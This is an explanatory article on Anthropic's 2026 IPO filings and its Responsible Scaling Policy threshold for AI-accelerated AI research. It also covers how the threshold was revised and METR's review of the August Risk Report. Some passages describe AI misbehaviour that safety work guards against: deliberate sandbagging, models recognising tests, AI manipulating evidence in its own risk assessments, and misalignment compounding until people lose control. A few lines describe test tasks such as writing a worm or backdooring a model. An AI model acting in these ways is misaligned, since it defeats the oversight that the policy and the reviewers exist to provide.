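# Anthropic's November 2026 IPO filings and the warning that Claude is nearing recursive self-improvement

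## What the filings are and what recursive self-improvement means

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Companies must file a disclosure document before doing this in the United States, and Anthropic filed its first public version on 26 October. In an amendment on 2 November, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet a threshold in its safety policy for AI speeding up AI development. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Roughly, it was claiming that AI was doubling, or would soon double, the pace at which its models improve. Anthropic did not claim in either amendment that Claude was building its own successors without people.

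Anthropic was founded in 2021, launched Claude in early 2023, and is one of the few firms that supply most of the frontier models businesses use, according to *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026). By the end of November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing it as a $1 trillion public company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) gives that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

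The safety policy is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which specifies the safeguards that different AI capabilities call for. Anthropic issued version 1.0 in September 2023, and the ninth version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the RSP, Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports on its models and safeguards. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI capabilities and conducts outside reviews of such reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR had access to the unredacted text of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, between the two amendments.

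### The S-1, its amendments and the risk factors

US law bars a company from offering shares to the public until it has registered the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualified for an exemption. The usual registration form is the S-1. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) describes its two parts. The first is the prospectus, the legal selling document that the company must deliver to everyone it offers or sells the shares to. The second contains exhibits and other information that the company files with the SEC but need not give to investors. The prospectus must cover the company's business, finances, management and risk factors, along with anything else needed to keep these disclosures from being misleading.

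SEC staff then review the document, and the company revises it, often more than once, labeling each revised version S-1/A. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* advises investors to check that they have the most recent filing, since the contents can change. According to the bulletin, staff look for disclosures that seem to break the rules or leave something important unclear. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment or guarantee that the document is complete or accurate, so the SEC never certified that AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The company and the others who help prepare the document remain responsible for its completeness and accuracy.

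The 10 November document was the second amendment to an S-1 registration statement that had been public for fifteen days. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC, and by late September Reuters had seen an early prospectus, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). The order matters because most of what the 10 November text adds is in how it differs from the two earlier public versions.

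Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts. Rijo puts Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in the second group because it added third-quarter results. The same document included the new wording about the safety threshold. It is not yet public whether SEC staff had asked for that wording. The agency posts its comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which here means mid-December at the earliest.

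The wording appears in the risk factors, the section where a company tells investors what could harm the business or the value of its shares. The form requires this section, and it has grown long. According to the law firm Cooley (2025), Microsoft's ran to a page and a half in 1986; Meta's ran to 22 pages in 2012 and that of the health-data company Tempus AI to 75 in 2024. Anthropic's October filing gave about 90 of some 300 pages to risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) called this an unusual amount of attention. The length looks fairly ordinary next to Tempus AI's, but few companies warn investors that products like theirs could, without proper safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

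A risk factor is weak evidence as a forecast, because a company loses little by listing an unnecessary risk but may face serious consequences for omitting a real one. A prospectus is also a sales document, and some investors will hear a warning about an AI that speeds up its own development as a boast. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) ("Anthropic warns that AI recursive self-improvement is close at hand"), observed that sceptics would read the November wording that way. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, had already called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, three days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September in favour of slowing frontier AI development. The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits the 10 November statement less well than the earlier ones, because "We have made a determination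 that we met it" is a statement of fact about the company's own decision, in a document whose accuracy the company has to answer for, whereas "We may meet the threshold" is a hedge.

### Three stages that share one name

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. People do less and less of the work as this continues.

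Writers define recursive self-improvement very differently. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* sets the looser condition of "little human input". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term even to AI that is merely "contributing to speeding up" AI research. Recursive self-improvement was well under way before 2026 by the loosest of these definitions, but has not started by the strictest. Distinguishing three stages, assistance, acceleration and autonomy, clears up much of the confusion over the filings.

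Assistance means that AI helps people do AI research. Nobody seriously disputes that this happens at Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Assistance can extend well beyond writing code. In April 2026 the company published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative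 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Acceleration means that AI measurably speeds up overall progress, so that models improve faster from year to year than they would have without it. Even extensive AI assistance does not guarantee this. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time a research project needs, and that AI makes the writing eight times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of its former time, so it runs about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would run at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast, because waiting for experiments to run, competing for chips and reviewing the code would still take time. Anthropic expects human review to become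 the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude writes. Models may also improve faster because a company has hired more people or bought more chips. The RSP's acceleration threshold belongs to this stage and is met, roughly, when the pace of progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason.

Informed sceptics object most strongly to the inference that AI is accelerating its own development because it assists with it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that the growing share of AI-written code showed the technology to be helpful, but not "a great leap". That seems right about lines of code, but it is a weaker objection to the measurements of the pace of development that Anthropic and METR presented later in the year.

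Autonomy means that AI builds its successors without people. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop", and the timeline in its June essay dates it "20XX?". In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), co-founder Jack Clark describes each new version of Claude as built by the version before it, "without human involvement". In May, Clark had told Axios there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic said in June that Claude still lacked judgement about goals: which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Full autonomy is also the stage that worries people most, because errors in a model's values could pass from one generation to the next with nobody in a position to notice.

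AI development can accelerate without ever becoming autonomous. Anthropic's essay describes one future in which development is largely automated and efficiency gains compound, but people still set directions and judge results. A weak version of the loop already runs in that future, since a better Claude speeds up the research that produces an even better Claude. This is probably why acceleration and autonomy are so often confused. The difference is whether the loop still needs people. As long as it does, they limit its speed and have some chance of stopping it.

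On 26 October Anthropic described acceleration as a hazard that it might not identify until after the fact. It presented autonomy as an ambition, at least as Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz takes "closing the loop" to be the core of the business plan and equates it with recursive self-improvement.

On 2 November the subject was again acceleration. IT之家 reported that Anthropic might soon reach its own standard for recursive self-improvement, but the policy term in the passage is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The same article relays two statements that suggest Anthropic did not mean autonomous self-improvement: it had found that no current model met the standard, and it did not intend to have Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight. Anthropic was partly responsible for the confusion, because the same filing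 presented the RSP as its plan for handling risks on the way to "recursive self-improvement", which makes it easy to mistake the acceleration threshold for recursive self-improvement itself.

The 10 November determination also concerned acceleration, and Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models. The day before, in the documentation for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Its chief executive still wrote of autonomy as in the future. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), offered a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, as a small step "to prevent full RSI". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the offer and considers it hopelessly small.

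### Dates, June to December 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a draft S-1 to the SEC in confidence |
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 of the RSP takes effect |
| August | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with an estimate of how far its progress has sped up |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay |
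| 29 September | TechSpot relays Reuters' account of an early prospectus |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its first public S-1 |
| 2 November | Anthropic files Amendment No. 1 and warns that it may "imminently" meet the acceleration threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August Risk Report and its own assessment of the speed-up |
| 10 November | Anthropic files its second amendment and states that it has met the threshold |
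| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 2 December | Häggström criticises the 14-day waiting period that Amodei offered in November |

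## How Anthropic defined the threshold, 2023 to July 2026

Anthropic introduced the acceleration threshold in October 2024 and revised it four times before declaring it met. Every version kept the core idea of two years of progress in one. The revisions changed the normal pace that Anthropic compared against and, more importantly, what it promised to do once progress had doubled.

### 2023 to 2025: from a replication test to a doubled pace

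Anthropic built version 1.0 of the RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks for testing this ability, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. They included writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines and planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

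In 2023, Anthropic set no separate threshold for AI research. It mentioned the subject only in an early guess about ASL-4, which might include a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so a thief who copies them has the model.) Anthropic gave no baseline or figure for that boost. Its concern was someone else's AI research, not Claude speeding up Anthropic's own.

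Anthropic committed to pausing training before a model's capabilities outstripped the containment measures in place. If a model in training came close to the next level before Anthropic had defined that level and set up the containment measures for it, the company would stop until it had done both. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from its own models would not be acceptable just because other companies' language models posed the same risk.

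Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set the company's first threshold for AI research. A model could meet it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, a measure that counts both the computing power that goes into a model and improvements in method that get more from the same computing power. The test for dramatic acceleration was an observed or projected thousandfold rise, within one year, in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Anthropic based this figure on two years of growth at the average rate for frontier models between early 2018 and early 2024, which it estimated at about 35-fold a year, and rounded 35 × 35 = 1,225 to about 1,000. It calculated the yearly rate by multiplying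 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3, an informal estimate, for improvements made after the main training run.

A model that met this threshold required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop thieves without state backing. Anthropic expected to also require security against state-level thieves and a reasoned case about the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, especially if the acceleration was dramatic. Anthropic kept the pause in a narrower form. If it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. It would not train any equally capable model until the security was ready.

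A footnote in version 2.0 also widened the exception, which no longer required an emergency involving a rogue state. If another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. Under version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, automating the work of an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, which required ASL-3 security and a case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security, meant to prevent theft by state-level attackers. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the thousandfold figure, the pause rule and the footnote about competitors.

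### February 2026: the pause commitment goes

With version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company returned to a single threshold. It would count as met once Anthropic judged a model capable of delivering, in one year, as much AI progress as two years had brought between 2018 and 2024. This was the old AI R&D-5 test without the number. The entry-level researcher disappeared from the policy, and so did the commitment to make a safety case once AI could do that researcher's job, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out. (They are researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.)

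The consequences of meeting the threshold changed more. Anthropic now separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It moved security against state-level thieves into the recommendations. Its own plan for the threshold was mainly security research, closer monitoring of its internal AI development, and Risk Reports with outside review. Several of these came from a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic described as public targets and "not hard commitments".

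Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause with two promises to delay, both of which depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their safeguards.

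Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, even though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the rewrite and called it likely enough to prepare for. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises don't cover, which expresses an attitude more than a commitment.

### The definition in version 3.4

Anthropic rewrote the test again five weeks after version 3.0. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 2 April, set two conditions, either of which would meet the threshold. The first was that Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second was that AI progress accelerated dramatically, for reasons likely related to automating AI research. Version 3.4 (2026), effective 8 July,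 kept both conditions but made the second harder to meet. The November filings concern the second condition.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reduces the threshold to two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself.) The full wording includes several other important parts.

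Under the policy's "observe or expect" wording, the threshold is met if Anthropic either measures a doubled pace or expects one. The policy sets no time limit or required level of confidence for that expectation. Forecasts had counted since 2024, when the wording was "observed or projected", and the November determination was based on them.

**"Double the rate of progress"** means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not 18-fold, because annual gains multiply. On a scale where capability rises by a steady number of points each year, 10 points a year becomes 20. Anthropic warns that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. The policy refers to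 progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" but does not name a measure for it.

Since July, the threshold has required the pace of progress to be double each of two baseline rates. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research, which was the only comparison in the April version. The second is the fastest extended progress Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models. The three-generation rule prevents one exceptional release from setting the bar too high. But the policy gives no date for when AI's contributions became significant. If progress was already speeding up for other reasons, a later date would bring faster years into the second baseline and make the threshold harder to reach.

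Anthropic must find it "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity. This is a low burden of proof, because AI need not be the only cause and Anthropic need not show that it was probably the main one.

**The direction of the trend.** Continuing the trend must also seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration", whereas in April it was enough that this "could" happen. A single jump in pace that nobody expects to lead to further acceleration would not qualify.

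Anthropic explained the July changes in the policy's changelog. Internal discussion had raised the possibility that overall progress could be steady or slowing, yet still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this should not meet the threshold, because whatever was holding progress back might keep offsetting AI's help. It wrote that the threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

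### The test applied to invented numbers

Suppose the fastest sustained rise in capability before AI contributed much to research was 10 points a year on some index. The threshold is met only if Anthropic sees or expects a rise of at least 20 points a year. That pace must also be double Anthropic's estimate of how fast the index would be rising today without AI's help.

| Pace now | Pace expected | Pace without AI's help | Does it meet the version 3.4 test? |
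| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 19 | 10 | No |
| 19 | 22 | 10 | Yes, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration looks likely |
| 22, wholly from more chips | 22 | 22 | No |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | No, though it could have met the April test |
| 22, partly from more chips | 22 | 15 | Depends on the reading |

If progress is at 19 points and Anthropic expects nothing faster, progress has nearly doubled but the threshold is not met. Once Anthropic expects 22, that expectation alone can satisfy the first condition, even while progress is still at 19. A company could therefore truthfully report that none of its current models meets the threshold and, soon afterwards, that it has met the threshold.

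If the 22 points come wholly from more chips, the threshold is not met, for two reasons. AI did not cause the doubling, and the pace is not double what Anthropic would otherwise expect, because with that many chips it would expect 22 points even without AI's help.

The row with 10 points is the situation that prompted the July revision. Ideas have become harder to find, and progress would have fallen to 5 points a year without AI, but AI has kept it at 10. The April wording could have required Anthropic to declare the threshold met, since 10 is double 5. The July wording does not, because it compares progress with the old record, and 10 is no faster than that.

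The last row is probably closest to real life, because AI companies add chips every year. Here the extra chips alone would have raised the pace from the historical 10 points to 15, and AI adds another 7, for a total of 22. AI therefore accounts for 7 of the 12 additional points, which most people would call substantial. Whether the total is high enough depends on what the pace "without AI" means. If it means the pace with today's chips and no AI help, the threshold is twice 15, or 30, and the case fails, but if it means the pace with chips growing as they used to, the threshold is 20 and the case passes. The policy does not specify which is right. Cotra's summary uses only the historical rate, and on that reading 22 is enough.

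### Did Anthropic loosen the policy as it grew?

The February rewrite drew the sharpest criticism. Semafor described it as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause. Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following the path of OpenAI, which began with commitments to transparency and then took billions of dollars from Microsoft. It quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models. Semafor quoted an executive telling the same magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

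Anthropic explained its reasons more fully when it announced version 3.0. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged its own top security level, meant to protect against the most capable states, to be "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of having them.

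Incentives also bear directly on what happened in November. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare a threshold met, since a declaration would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Under the 2025 wording, a finding of dramatic acceleration called for at least enough security to stop state-level thieves. Under version 3.4, the same finding triggers measures that Anthropic already planned to take. This makes an honest declaration much easier, but it also makes the declaration worth less as a safeguard. How one weighs these effects depends mostly on whether one believes that Anthropic would ever have paused.

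Williams and Freund doubted that it would. They were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive, partly because they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible alarm, and a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's example.

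People disagree about how firm the commitment was. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause its biggest change. They note that others think the original commitment was stronger than that phrase suggests. Karnofsky's description fits the 2024 and 2025 versions, in which the footnote about competitors made every safeguard conditional, but not the 2023 version, which explicitly stated "We commit to pause training" and whose only stated exception was an extreme emergency. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, but a reader in 2023 had good reason to expect that amendments would keep the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund also criticize Anthropic for letting people continue to believe the commitment was binding.

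Anthropic also dropped or loosened commitments other than the pause. Its changelog records that in 2024 it doubled the interval for one kind of evaluation from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below, and that May it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand. In July 2026 it stopped guaranteeing all regular-clearance staff access to fully unredacted Risk Reports and instead promised access to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. It gave a reason for each change, and several are sensible on their own. A few revisions tightened the policy. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on the policy, demand external reviews of Risk Reports and approve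 the reviewers. The ASL-3 protections already in force also stayed in place.

The July change to the threshold itself is harder to judge. Anthropic's reasoning holds if the aim is to detect a runaway process, since steady progress is not one. But Anthropic also warns in the policy that by this stage AI systems might be doing much of the research behind its own risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger would be just as great in the hypothetical case where AI keeps progress at 10 points instead of 5. A separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers part of this danger.

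The change also came four months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. It may have delayed the declaration, depending on how fast Anthropic thought its models would have improved without AI. Anthropic makes that estimate itself, writes the test, can revise it with its board's approval after consulting the Trust, and decides when it has met the test.

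## June to September 2026: the first warnings and the August estimate

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, three days after confidentially submitting its draft S-1. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote the essay for the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the company, and drew on previously unreleased internal data.

### What Anthropic measured in June

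The essay's figures for merged code (Claude's share of more than 80% and the eightfold rise per engineer) show how much Claude produced but give little idea of how hard the work was. Favaro and Clark also reported several measurements of difficulty.

| Measurement | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest software tasks Claude can do, by the time they take a person | About 4 minutes (Claude Opus 3, March 2024) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
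| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | About 52-fold (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher who then went off course | 51% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 64% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

The first row uses METR's measure, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. That length had been doubling roughly every four months, where it had previously doubled every seven. Favaro and Clark expected that, if the trend held, models would in 2026 manage tasks that take a person days, and in 2027 tasks that take a person weeks. For the second row, another Claude model judged whether each coding session had succeeded without corrections from the user.

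For the third, Anthropic gives every new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Favaro and Clark warned against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world gain in training speed, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

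In March, Anthropic had also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark thought the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a post that 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes in its reading list, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten Greenblatt's forecasts of when AI will match people.

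One of Favaro and Clark's examples suggests another reason for caution. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but they list it among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. If the job was not worth four years of anyone's time, counting it as four years of extra output exaggerates what the company gained.

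### Is more code self-improvement?

Critics objected that a company whose staff direct an AI to write more code has a good tool, not a system that improves itself. Giansiracusa made a similar point to Scientific American. Favaro and Clark agreed that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. They also considered a version of the objection, that choosing what to work on, which people still do, may be the most important part of research.

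Favaro and Clark replied that AI research rarely depends on brilliant new ideas. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people can direct far more research when they no longer have to do the rest of the work. They concluded that progress would keep compounding even on this conservative reading.

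This does not settle the matter, because faster labour does not remove other bottlenecks. Favaro and Clark reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

They also suggested that good judgement might be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. Their evidence is in the last row of the table. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher was about to take a detour, showed Mythos Preview only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's next step better than the researcher's 64% of the time.

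Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the test favours the model. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates are accurate, Claude would beat researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions left room for improvement, and Anthropic's researchers are presumably better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is evidence that Claude improved, but it started well below the level of the people it would have to replace.

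The critics were therefore right about autonomy in June. But the essay's figures measured how much work people and Claude got done, so they did not show whether the models were improving faster as a result.

### Three futures and a conditional slowdown

Favaro and Clark described three possible outcomes. In the first, progress stalls because returns to scale diminish, good judgement needs a new idea, or chips and electricity run short. They thought this unlikely, since no capability they could measure had yet levelled off. In the second, people still direct largely automated development, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. They thought the evidence pointed to this second outcome.

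In the third future, AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power determines the pace. Favaro and Clark were least certain whether anyone in this future would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Models might find solutions that people had missed, or be wise enough to stop. Or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

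Favaro and Clark thought slowing down would probably be good if it gave society more time, but harmful if it only let the least careful developers catch up. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Countries took decades to build verification systems for arms treaties, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. One company could pause alone immediately, but they expected this to do little more than change which company was ahead.

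Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if such checks existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but they proposed no answers. In Fortune the next day, Nolan (2026) described the company as "urging an industrywide pause", which overstates Anthropic's position. Scientific American reported more accurately that Anthropic wanted companies to be ready to slow down.

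### The August Risk Report

In mid-August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed its models as of 15 July. The report concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it but was not broadly slowing development. Unreleased models matter here because a company can still use them to build the next model.

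Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from narrower misalignment. It also considered "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could across many pieces of work, a danger that bears directly on automated research. Anthropic acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. It included a review of the assessment by Claude itself, which would be less reliable if Claude were hiding something but is harmless as one check among several.

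The public version covered the speed of research only briefly. It said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported, and that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic concluded that it had not met the acceleration threshold, which it had reworded one week before the date the report covers. As SiliconANGLE noted, the company added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

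In the private version, which METR read, however, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

These statements are consistent. If the central estimate was 1.95 and Anthropic saw a 40% chance that the true figure was higher, the chance that it exceeded two would be somewhat under 40%, which is less likely than not but certainly plausible. So the public sentence fairly reported what Anthropic thought more likely. But it did not show how close the estimate was to two, because "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.3 as easily as 1.95, and the admission of lower confidence did not reveal which.

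Anthropic later said it redacted parts of METR's evidence because the details could help other developers go faster. That reason makes sense for redacting training methods but is less convincing for redacting a sentence about how sure the company was.

Even so, Anthropic was disclosing more than it had to. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them. He found this one moderately reassuring overall, despite some alarming details, on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

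### METR's review of the estimate

In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

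METR had access to the private version of the August report and to extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The second finding rests partly on METR's calculation, from figures in the private report, that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (early signs of how fast its models are improving) implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and two amounts to about eleven days of normal progress over a year, which is too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect. METR's own estimate for October, published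 the same day, was also about two, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three.

The policy's "observe or expect" wording strengthens the case, because Anthropic put its current pace just below two and had a stronger model than any it sold, so it needed a reason not to expect two soon. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high. The evidence therefore supports little more than "plausible", and METR did not claim that Anthropic had certainly crossed the threshold.

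METR could still agree that the risk was low because it treats the threshold as an early warning. Doubling the pace of research shortens the time available to notice and fix problems in later, more capable models, but does not by itself harm anyone. Such a warning is useful only if it comes while current models are still fairly safe. METR reported that AI at Anthropic was mainly helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of training. The danger Favaro and Clark described, in which flaws compound as models build their successors, depends on much more independence than that.

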